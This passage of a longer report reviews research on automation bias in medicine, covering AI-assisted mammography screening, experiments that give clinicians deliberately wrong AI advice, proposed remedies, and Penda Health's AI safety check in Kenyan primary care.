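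AI can act as an additional reader. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, two radiologists and an AI system each read every mammogram, and a consensus meeting discussed any that at least one of the three had flagged. Gommers reports that adding the AI raised cancer detection by nearly 7%, but also raised consensus discussions by 46% and recalls by 5%. Using the AI in place of one radiologist raised detection by 4% and cut recalls by 4%. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the radiologists could not see the AI's results, so the software could not bias their own readings.

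AI can also mark suspicious areas for the radiologist. Screening programmes differ in when they show the marks. In the Capital Region of Denmark, radiologists are supposed to evaluate the images themselves first. In PRAIM, a study at twelve German screening units, the software showed a suspicious finding only after a radiologist had decided not to recall the woman.

Finally, AI can sort mammograms before anyone reads them, so that those with low scores go to one radiologist and the rest to two. This is often called triage, and it saves the most work of the three uses.

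### Twelve wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to read with a simulated system that they believed was a new AI. The system suggested a BI-RADS category for each case, and its display included a heatmap that could be switched off (Medical Xpress, 2023). The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

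The table shows how often readers chose the correct category. The last column is an average calculated from the other two, weighted for 28 correct suggestions and 12 wrong ones.

| Readers | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | All 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

A reader who copied every AI suggestion would have scored 70%. Inexperienced readers scored lower, and very experienced readers scored only slightly higher. Inexperienced readers were also less confident in their own ratings, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*.

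The experiment can't show whether the suggestions did more harm than good, because nobody read the mammograms without them. By the break-even formula in the first section, suggestions with this error rate would have helped the inexperienced readers if their unaided score was below 62% and hurt them if it was higher. Without an unaided group, it is also hard to tell how much of the drop came from bad advice and how much from difficult images.

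The 30% error rate is far higher than Sánchez considers realistic for systems in clinical use, but the experiment doesn't necessarily exaggerate the bias. Radiologists would probably stop trusting a system that was wrong so often, whereas one that is rarely wrong may make them less watchful.

The setting was also artificial, since no patient's care depended on the answers, and radiologists may not do their best work in such studies. *ESR Essentials*, practice recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, summarises a review in which AI outperformed radiologists in reader studies but did only about as well as radiologists had in actual screening. The measure was strict too, because a wrong BI-RADS category does not always change whether a woman is recalled.

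A later experiment in Gommers's thesis makes the missing comparison. Nine Dutch radiologists read 150 mammograms three times: without AI, with marks from Transpara, a commercial AI system, shown on request, and with those marks shown immediately. Half of the women had cancer, and the researchers deliberately included 48 cases that the software got wrong.

On the 102 cases that the software got right, the radiologists' AUC (the same accuracy measure as for the sepsis models) rose from 0.90 without AI to 0.97 with it. On the 48 cases that the software got wrong, their AUC without AI was only 0.38. That is worse than guessing, which would score 0.5, so the radiologists often misread the same images as the software even without its advice. The wrong advice lowered their AUC further, to 0.23 when the software showed its marks on request and 0.21 when it showed them immediately.

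Across all 150 cases, the AUC was 0.80 without AI and 0.83 with it. The gain was not statistically significant, but there was no sign of overall harm, even though the software was wrong on almost a third of the cases. Delaying the marks made no clear difference. But the radiologists saw the software's overall rating immediately in both versions, so the study did not test what happens when they form a view before seeing any output.

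### Where radiologists look

Eye tracking gives some idea of how AI changes the way radiologists read mammograms. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 12 Dutch radiologists as they read 150 mammograms with and without AI. Half of the mammograms showed cancer. The AI rated each examination's risk, and the radiologists clicked a button to see its marks.

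With AI, the radiologists' gaze covered less of the breast (9.5% of its area, compared with 11.1% without AI) but stayed longer on the areas that contained a cancer (5.4 seconds, compared with 4.4). They didn't reach those areas any sooner, probably because they began with their usual search and requested the AI's marks afterwards. Their AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97 with AI, while the software alone scored 0.99.

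Average reading time hardly changed, at about 30 seconds. But the radiologists spent less time on examinations that the software rated low-risk (20 seconds instead of 25) and more on those it rated medium-high (47 instead of 37). In a real programme, where most examinations are low-risk, this could save a lot of time. The study can't show whether reading low-risk examinations faster would lead radiologists to miss cancers, because none of the cancers in it had a low-risk rating.

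The researchers also sorted the missed cancers by cause: the reader never looked at the cancer, looked at it for a second or less, or looked for longer and still decided not to recall the patient. The percentages imply that AI cut the first two kinds of miss from about 71 to 34, but the third only from 94 to 81. The change in the proportions of the three causes was not statistically significant, but it fits the idea that the AI's marks help readers find a cancer more than they help them judge it.

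Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied what happens when the software is wrong. Ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and then again with AI six weeks later. The software had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases and marked something harmless in another 14.

For cancers that the software missed, experienced readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it on the same images. But they correctly cleared more of the cases that the software had falsely marked, 39% with AI compared with 21% without it.

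The display may explain the second result. It showed every region that scored at least 10 out of 100, so a mark with a low score could have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a false finding without the software. The software marked three regions with scores of 35, 35 and 10, and only two readers then marked a false finding.

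The readers may simply have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would also have led them to find fewer cancers and clear more healthy women. The study can't rule this out because everyone read without AI first.

The changes in eye movement were small. On cancers that the software missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. They evidently kept looking at the images, so much of the loss may have come from how they judged what they saw. Marks also took time to assess. Readers spent 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more.

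Experience may protect readers better against a false mark than against a missing one, because a false mark gives them something specific to examine and reject. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans, inexperienced readers called 63% of healthy scans unremarkable without AI and 23% when the software had falsely marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable in both cases. Each figure is based on only 30 readings.

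### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned women in Sweden's national screening programme to AI-supported reading or standard double reading, and its analysis included 105,934 of them. In the AI group, the Transpara software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and provided decision support during the reading. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Gommers notes that the trial kept separate worklists and gave the single-reading list only to experienced radiologists.

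This cut the number of readings by 44%, from two per woman to an average of about 1.12. Ignoring consensus meetings, that means roughly one mammogram in eight had two readers and the rest had one.

Sánchez gives the results:

- **Cancers found at screening.** The AI group had 6.4 per 1,000 women and the double-reading group 5.0, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%).
- **False alarms.** Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.
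- **Interval cancers.** The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women and the double-reading group 1.76, a ratio of 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18).
- **Sensitivity.** It was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% with double reading.

The interval-cancer result matters most for safety, because a programme that gave most women only one reader could easily have missed more cancers. The result met the trial's test for being no worse than double reading. A position paper from the *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) describes it as a 12% reduction, while noting that this was not significant, and says the trial confirms AI's role in the future of screening. The confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial has shown that AI-supported reading is an acceptable replacement for double reading, but not that it prevents interval cancers.

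Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed before the next screening. The next round would presumably have caught some of them, and finding these earlier may spare women harsher treatment. Others may never have caused symptoms, and detecting such cancers is called overdiagnosis. The position paper favors the first explanation because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The higher sensitivity doesn't show which explanation is right, because overdiagnosed cancers raise it as much as dangerous ones do. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

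Denmark's results agree with this. After the Capital Region introduced AI triage and marks, detection rose by 17%, false positives fell by 32% and the reading workload fell by 34%. These figures compare periods before and after the change, so they are weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

### How a programme can improve while its readers stay biased

MASAI compared two complete ways of reading mammograms, and its main results don't show how often radiologists made a mistake because they followed the software. It therefore doesn't establish that Swedish radiologists resist wrong advice. A screening programme can improve overall even if its readers are badly biased, because the software succeeds and fails on different groups of cancers.

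In a screening programme like the Dutch one, two radiologists find about 75 of every 100 cancers and miss the other 25. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of cancers found at screening and 45% of interval cancers. At those rates, it would give its top score to 65 of the 75 cancers the radiologists found and 11 of the 25 they missed.

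The other ten of the 75 now go to a single radiologist, who may be reassured by the low score. If she missed four of them, that would be a serious effect of bias and of losing the second reader. The programme would still find more cancers overall if its radiologists found five of the 11 that double reading missed. MASAI's results suggest that the AI group also gained many of the slower cancers that double reading misses and the next round finds. The calculation is optimistic in one respect, because a top score doesn't prove that the software marked the right spot, and some interval cancers were not visible at the time.

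Sorting may also improve readers' attention. A list of high-scoring mammograms contains far more cancers than usual, and Gommers cites evidence that readers find a larger share of cancers when cancers are common. The same effect could make readers less alert on the low-scoring list, where cancers are even rarer than in ordinary screening and nobody reads the images a second time.

Even if a screening programme finds more cancers in total with AI, a woman whose cancer the software misses may be worse off than she would have been under double reading. Programmes already accept some missed cancers to limit false alarms, but the possible harm to these women is a reason to record cancers found later in women with low AI scores.

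### When one reader is enough

European guidelines recommend double reading. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* points out that a shortage of experienced breast radiologists makes this hard to sustain in several countries. A programme without enough staff may have to choose between single reading for some women and longer waits for everyone.

In triage, the model scores each mammogram and the screening programme decides which scores call for a second reader. MASAI sent only mammograms with the top score to two readers, while Denmark sent a smaller share of mammograms to single reading than MASAI did. The developer also has influence, because an update to the model can change which women get a second reader. A newer version of Transpara gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. Someone at the programme therefore has to check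 whether the old threshold still makes sense after an update.

The remaining radiologist has the whole image and the training to read it, so it seems fair to hold her responsible for missing an obvious tumour. It would be less fair to hold her responsible for missing a subtle cancer that a second reader might have caught, because she didn't choose to work without one. But if her name is the only one on the report, she is the easiest person to blame. A later section covers mock-jury experiments that test how people judge radiologists in cases like this.

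Researchers often recommend making radiologists feel accountable. Dratsch listed this as a safeguard, along with showing the software's confidence and teaching users how it reaches its results. Gommers also thinks accountability matters when readers search less of the breast. But it can't replace a second reader. Taib and colleagues instead advise software vendors to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false marks. They say vendors should do this without adding more marks.

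In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand warn that automation bias can impair readers' ability to oversee AI tools. They also describe the opposite problem, in which people reject an algorithm's output because it comes from an algorithm. They note that recent studies cast doubt on the hope that a radiologist and an AI tool will catch each other's errors.

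National screening programmes are adopting AI at different speeds. Germany's programme requires two radiologists to read each mammogram independently, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains, so the PRAIM study kept both readers and added AI. Norway is recruiting for a randomised trial of AI triage, and the Netherlands plans to introduce AI in 2028.

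Gommers expects some mammograms will eventually have no human reader. She would limit this to cases where the software rates the cancer risk as low with high certainty. Her colleagues simulated a related scheme, in which the AI made the recall decision when its certainty was high and two radiologists made it in the remaining cases. In the simulation, this cut the reading workload by nearly 40% with similar recall and detection rates. The scheme hasn't been tried in live screening, and in surveys most women still want at least one person to read their mammogram. A Dutch trial now under discussion, PROTECTED-AI, would test AI as the only reader of mammograms it rates as normal. Radiologists would still read those mammograms outside the trial, and their readings would determine the women's care.

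## Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice

In Dratsch's mammogram study and others like it, researchers create the wrong advice themselves, so they control how often the machine is wrong and know which answers are wrong. However, the planted errors may not resemble those that real software makes.

### A model that mistakes old age for pneumonia

In December 2023, Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an experiment of this kind in *JAMA*. The university's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports 457 participants, all hospital doctors, nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Each worked through nine vignettes (short case descriptions) of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged separately whether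 pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were causes.

The first two vignettes came without AI, to measure unaided accuracy. The next six came with a model's rating of each diagnosis. Miliard, in *JAMA research*, explains that three of the six used a standard model and three used a model the team had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

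A random half of the clinicians also saw an explanation of each rating, a heatmap over the X-ray showing which areas had most influenced the model. For the age-biased model, the heatmap highlighted features such as low bone density, which can indicate a patient's age but not pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought these heatmaps were obvious and expected clinicians to notice the fault.

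The accuracy figures in the table come from AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Applying the break-even formula to them gives the last row.

| | Rating only | Rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Break-even share of biased ratings | 20% | 33% |

The biased model lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, mainly because they accepted diagnoses that the patients did not have. Adding heatmaps made the drop 2.2 points smaller, a difference that could be due to chance.

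The FDA has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. This experiment suggests that clinicians' review shouldn't be relied on, at least for heatmaps. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but the clinician has to work out how. A clinician could easily attribute a bright patch over a collarbone to imprecise software. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that an AI model could be systematically biased for or against particular groups of patients. The participants were fairly young (median age 34) and answered a web survey with no patient in front of them.

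### How often the biased model could appear

By the formula in the first section, a tool stops helping on average when the share of bad cases reaches (*R* − *U*)/(*R* − *W*). Here *U* is the clinicians' unaided accuracy, *R* their accuracy with the standard model and *W* their accuracy with the biased one. The share in question is the share of cases that the biased model rates, which differs from the share of wrong ratings, because the standard model sometimes errs and the biased model is sometimes right. Without heatmaps, the result is

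$$e^* = \frac{75.9 - 73.0}{75.9 - 61.7} = \frac{2.9}{14.2} \approx 0.20.$$

The average gain therefore falls to zero once the biased model rates one case in five. With heatmaps, the same calculation gives 4.4/13.5, or about one case in three.

This calculation assumes that the vignettes with and without AI were equally hard, that every wrong answer matters equally and that clinicians would trust the ratings just as much if bad ones were rarer or more common. It also treats the percentages as exact, which is the most doubtful assumption because the gain from the standard model is small. The break-even share would fall to 8% if the true gain were 1 point and rise to 31% if it were 5 points. The apparent advantage of the heatmaps is about as large as that uncertainty.

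A real hospital would have one model that works for most patients and fails for some. If the fault affected 10% of patients, the hospital's average accuracy would still rise by about 1.5 points (0.9 × 2.9 − 0.1 × 11.3). Anyone who monitored only the average would call the model a success, even though accuracy for the affected patients had dropped by 11 points. In an editorial quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, Khera and colleagues similarly argued that if clinicians defer to a model, patients benefit where it performs well and may be harmed where it does not.

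### Doctors with training in AI

Clinicians who know more about AI might do better. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the protocol for a trial among doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The results appeared in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, first as a preprint and later in *NEJM AI*.

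The 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, use conventional resources or do both. The researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases for a random half of the doctors. Three reviewers who did not know which group a doctor belonged to scored the doctor's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

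Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the error-free set and 76.1% with the flawed set. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

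The 14-point loss is an average over six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. If the doctors who never consulted ChatGPT also lost nothing on those cases, the loss among those who did consult it was about 40 points. These rough figures suggest that the 14-point average understates how much reading a wrong recommendation lowered a doctor's score.

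The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead doctors who have taken a 20-hour course. It can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether doctors given the flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

### Whether the machine matters

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source. A referral letter with the wrong diagnosis can mislead them, and so can a confident colleague who is wrong. Qazi's trial compared right advice with wrong advice, and both came from ChatGPT, so the 14-point difference measures the effect of misinformation. That effect is automation bias only if it also mattered that the advice came from a machine.

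A control group that received the same wrong text from a human source would separate the two explanations. In the full design, some doctors would get right advice and others wrong advice, half of each group would believe that it came from ChatGPT, and the other half would believe that it came from a senior colleague. The wording would be identical. If *A* is average accuracy, the part of the loss that comes from the machine label is

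$$B = (A_{\text{right, AI}} - A_{\text{wrong, AI}}) - (A_{\text{right, colleague}} - A_{\text{wrong, colleague}}).$$

Suppose wrong advice lowers scores by 14 points under the ChatGPT label. If it also lowers them by 14 points under the colleague's name, *B* is zero and Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right. If it lowers them by only 6 points under the colleague's, the ChatGPT label accounts for the other 8. A fifth group with no advice would show whether either kind of wrong advice is worse than none.

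Jabbour's team did include a ninth vignette with advice from a hypothetical colleague, but one vignette can't support a comparison with three biased ones. Other experiments have the same gap as Qazi's. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) found that clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. The paper treats this as characteristic of automation bias, but wrong advice from a person might have produced the same drop.

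*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which AI advice influenced final decisions significantly more than human advice did. Sánchez considers it plausible that the fluent, assured prose of language models makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

Wrong advice harms the patient whatever the reason a doctor trusts it, but the remedy depends on that reason. If doctors trust text more because a machine wrote it, teaching them to be wary of AI should help. If they trust any plausible text, that teaching would not address the cause, and it would be better to reduce the number of errors or make the text easier to check.

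### Unsafe doses at the bedside

Doctors do reject wrong advice in some settings. Festor and colleagues put 38 intensive-care doctors, one at a time, in a simulated ward at Imperial College London with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The patients had sepsis, and the doctor had to choose hourly doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. After the doctor examined the patient and chose the doses, a screen showed a recommendation that appeared to come from an AI but that the researchers had written. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which called for extreme overdoses or underdoses.

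Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out automatically. The figure is 92% with doctors who asked for a senior opinion included, since that would probably have led to the same result. The nurse then followed a script to argue for the unsafe dose in half of the unsafe scenarios, and changed the doctors' minds only 5% of the time.

This result is much better than Jabbour's or Qazi's, at least partly because of the study's design. The unsafe doses were extreme, which the researchers acknowledge may have inflated the stopping rate. The doctors had already committed to their own doses, had no time pressure, and knew that nobody had yet tested the system on live patients. Asking the doctors about stopping the machine also prompted them to look for a reason to stop it.

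They also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. In a working system where only 10 recommendations in 1,000 were unsafe, doctors who behaved this way would stop about 8 of them, along with 287 safe ones. Stopping a safe recommendation does not necessarily harm the patient, since the doctor may choose an equally good dose, but it removes most of the reason for having the system.

Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors hint at how they caught the errors. They fixated on unsafe recommendations 37% more often than on safe ones, but did not look more at the explanations on the screen, the patient's chart or the monitor. They probably compared the recommended dose with the one they already had in mind and saw that it was far off.

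### Giving up a right answer

Jabbour's and Qazi's experiments can't show how often doctors abandon their own correct answers, because that requires recording their answer to each case before they see the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) did this with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI system's estimates. In each round, they assessed half of the images under a time limit.

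The AI system improved the experts' overall performance. But in 38 of the 560 assessments (7%), an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing its inaccurate estimate. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it did make the final estimates in them further from the truth.

Psychologists measure this kind of influence as the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}.$$

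An expert who first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% gives the advice a weight of 0.5. In a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate, and that its influence grew under time pressure. This would explain why the errors got larger but not more frequent, since a hurried expert moves further towards the same wrong number. More experienced experts relied on the AI system less. No group repeated the task without AI, so the 7% may be slightly too high as a measure of bias. The older before-and-after studies that Goddard reviewed also lacked such a group.

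It is also a share of all assessments, including those where the AI system was right or the expert was already wrong. A more informative figure is how often doctors give up a right answer when the advice is wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) make it possible to compare the two in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a language-model system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. In their experiment, 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw CORA's answer with its citations, and could then change their own. CORA's wrong answers were its own mistakes.

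Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones, which is only 3% of the 736 answers. But there were just 48 occasions on which the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, and the doctor gave up the right answer on 17 of them, or 35%. (The other six spoiled answers came when CORA was right, so people do change correct answers for reasons other than bad advice.)

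The published counts also let readers compare the same doctors' accuracy on the same questions with and without the tool, a comparison that most of this literature lacks.

| | CORA right (644 answers) | CORA wrong (92 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 73% | 52% |
| Doctor with CORA | 90% | 34% |

CORA raised accuracy by 16 points when it was right and lowered it by 18 when it was wrong. Since only one answer in eight was wrong, the doctors gained overall. With gains and losses of this size, CORA would stop helping only if it were wrong almost half the time. The break-even error rate in Jabbour was much lower because the standard model added only 3 points to accuracy, so fewer errors would cancel the gain.

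Chanda and colleagues also asked the doctors whether each cited source supported CORA's answer. When CORA was wrong and the doctor thought none of the citations supported it, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%). When at least one citation seemed to support the wrong answer, the doctor kept the right one in 8 of 23 cases (35%). Doctors were also more likely to adopt correct advice when the citations seemed to support it (77%) than when they didn't (34%).

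The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random. Doctors who already find an answer convincing may read its sources more generously, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Still, the doctors who read the sources and found them supportive did roughly what the designers of such systems hope for, and in most of these cases they reached the wrong answer.

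### A traffic light from other models

In their second trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to reduce the damage. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes an experiment in which 72 AI-trained doctors again had six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations if they wished. Three of the six recommendations contained planted errors, and this time both groups received the flawed set.

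The treatment group also got two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give the doctors a realistic starting expectation. The second was a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. Doctors could use it to decide which recommendations were worth checking. The researchers produced the rating by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families.

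Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is about half the size of the loss in the first trial, but the two trials used different models and different doctors, so the comparison does not show that the cues undo half of the harm.

The range of plausible effects is wide. Every doctor in the treatment group had both cues, so the trial can't separate their effects. The traffic light seems the more likely cause, since a general accuracy figure doesn't show which three recommendations are wrong.

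The planted errors may also have made the light look more reliable than it would be in practice. Three other models may easily spot an error that a researcher inserts into an otherwise sound recommendation. A natural error could be harder for them to spot, because models that learn from similar text may make the same mistake about an unusual disease. The light would then be green beside a wrong answer, and the doctor could trust that answer more than she would have without the light. A trial with uncorrected natural errors would test this.

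### Who gives the first opinion

Designers can also change when doctors see the AI output. If doctors anchor on whatever they see first, making them commit to a diagnosis before they see the output should protect them. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view, especially if it came with a language model's explanation.

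Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared the two orders among 70 US doctors using a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, doctors saw the AI analysis first and then wrote their own. In the other, they wrote their answers first, using conventional resources, and then pasted them into the system along with the case. In both groups the system could also summarise where doctor and AI agreed and disagreed, and critique each diagnosis.

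Doctors who saw the AI analysis before answering scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the analysis. The 3-point difference in final scores was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient, doctors who saw the AI analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

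This is compatible with the Columbia finding, although the two seem to conflict. The AI system alone averaged 87%, well above the unaided doctors, and nobody had planted errors in its output. Under those conditions, a doctor who defers more will usually score higher. The same deference would have hurt the doctors in Qazi's trials, so Everett's result provides little evidence about which order is safer when the advice is wrong.

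The trial also found that doctors' answers could anchor the AI system. When doctors gave their answers first, all three of their initial diagnoses appeared in the AI output in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the system had not seen them. The system's instructions were to disregard the doctor's answers, but it evidently did not always do so. A second opinion that repeats the first is worth little and may give the doctor unearned confidence. The obvious fix is to record the doctor's answers but send the system only the case.

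Doctors who commit to an answer before seeing AI advice are still willing to change it. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors answer questions about a patient with chest pain before and after they saw GPT-4's advice. Their accuracy rose by about 18 percentage points. In Everett's trial, though, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after doctors consulted the AI system as a second opinion.

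### Which remedies have support

Of the four remedies, a confidence display has the best evidence, with one randomised trial that deliberately gave wrong advice and some older support in Goddard's review. It still needs to be tested with naturally occurring errors.

Explanations have the weakest evidence as a safeguard against wrong advice. Heatmaps that exposed the AI's fault did not significantly help the clinicians in Jabbour's study, and the intensive-care doctors did not turn to the explanations when the advice was unsafe. Citations helped doctors reject wrong answers only when the doctors could see that the sources did not support those answers. An explanation may still be useful when it points to something the clinician can check independently, such as the measurements behind a TREWS sepsis alert.

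Research on training still lacks a simple experiment that gives the same wrong advice to doctors who have taken a course in AI and doctors who haven't. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 simulation study, cites work suggesting that doctors gain more from language models after training in AI. That may well be true, but such training might not teach them to notice when a model is wrong.

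Where the model's errors are dangerous and doctors have time to form a view, it is reasonable to have them commit to it before seeing the model's advice. This may reduce accuracy somewhat where the model is much more accurate than the doctors. A later section covers the experiments on a different kind of remedy, making someone else responsible for the outcome.

Any of these remedies could go too far, because doctors also ignore good advice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026), in *First, do NOHARM*, gave 101 US doctors real questions that general doctors had sent to specialists. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their treatment plans, but the doctors often left out valuable recommendations it had made and still scored lower than many AI systems did alone. A remedy that made doctors ignore more advice, both good and bad, would look like a success in a trial that measured only how often they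 rejected wrong advice.

Planted errors also tend to be false statements, whereas most of the dangerous errors in Wu's tests of the AI systems themselves were omissions. More than 80% of the potentially severe ones involved leaving out something that the patient needed. A doctor can't catch an omission by checking each sentence of the advice. She has to know what should have been there, and a warning light on the text would help only if the models behind it noticed the gap. Omissions are harder to build into an experiment than false statements, but they are probably the more important thing to test. (Doctors also leave errors uncorrected in messages that AI drafts for them, as a later section describes.)

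Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases and simulations. One trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that doctors were adopting a chatbot's assessments wholesale. A classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is mildly reassuring about copying, but the trial planted no errors in the chatbot's advice, so it could not show whether doctors would have caught them.

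## An AI safety check in Kenyan primary care

Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a language model during ordinary visits. Its tool, AI Consult, reads the electronic record as the clinician fills it in and gives feedback on the entries. Most users are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year supervised internship. They treat patients of every age and often have no senior colleague to ask.

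An earlier version gave advice only when clinicians pressed a button. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that they used it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits between February and October 2024, although use rose from 4% to 47% during that period. It also warns that overconfident clinicians tend not to ask for help. In January 2025 Penda introduced a version that runs automatically on every visit.

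### One consultation

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-year-old who had vomited four times. The clinician recorded the child's vital signs, history and examination, ordered tests and entered a diagnosis of bacterial tonsillitis.

A check starts whenever the clinician finishes typing in a key field (chief complaint, clinical notes, investigations, diagnosis or medications) and moves to another part of the screen. The record software then sends the notes so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also sends Penda's instructions, which include a summary of local guidelines and examples of when to use each colour. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

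- **Green** means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- **Yellow** means moderate concerns and appears as a ringing bell, which the clinician can ignore.
- **Red** means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up. The clinician must acknowledge it before continuing, but doesn't have to change anything.

In this case the blood test showed anaemia but the diagnosis didn't include it, so the clinician got a red alert and added iron deficiency anaemia to the record. The diagnosis of bacterial tonsillitis stayed, although the child had tested negative for strep, a common bacterial cause. The published alert doesn't include the strep result.

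Penda took several attempts to get the timing right. It first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. It added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert was coming. In one test version, acknowledging a red alert set off another check, which could produce a string of pop-ups about notes the clinician hadn't finished.

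Penda set the alert thresholds mainly by rewording its instructions to the model. Missing vital signs, for example, trigger a red alert. Gaps in the patient's history did too at first, until Penda decided that acting on all those alerts would require its clinicians to change how they wrote notes too much. Penda wanted red alerts to be rare and accurate enough to avoid the alert fatigue that sepsis alarms cause.

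### The rollout study

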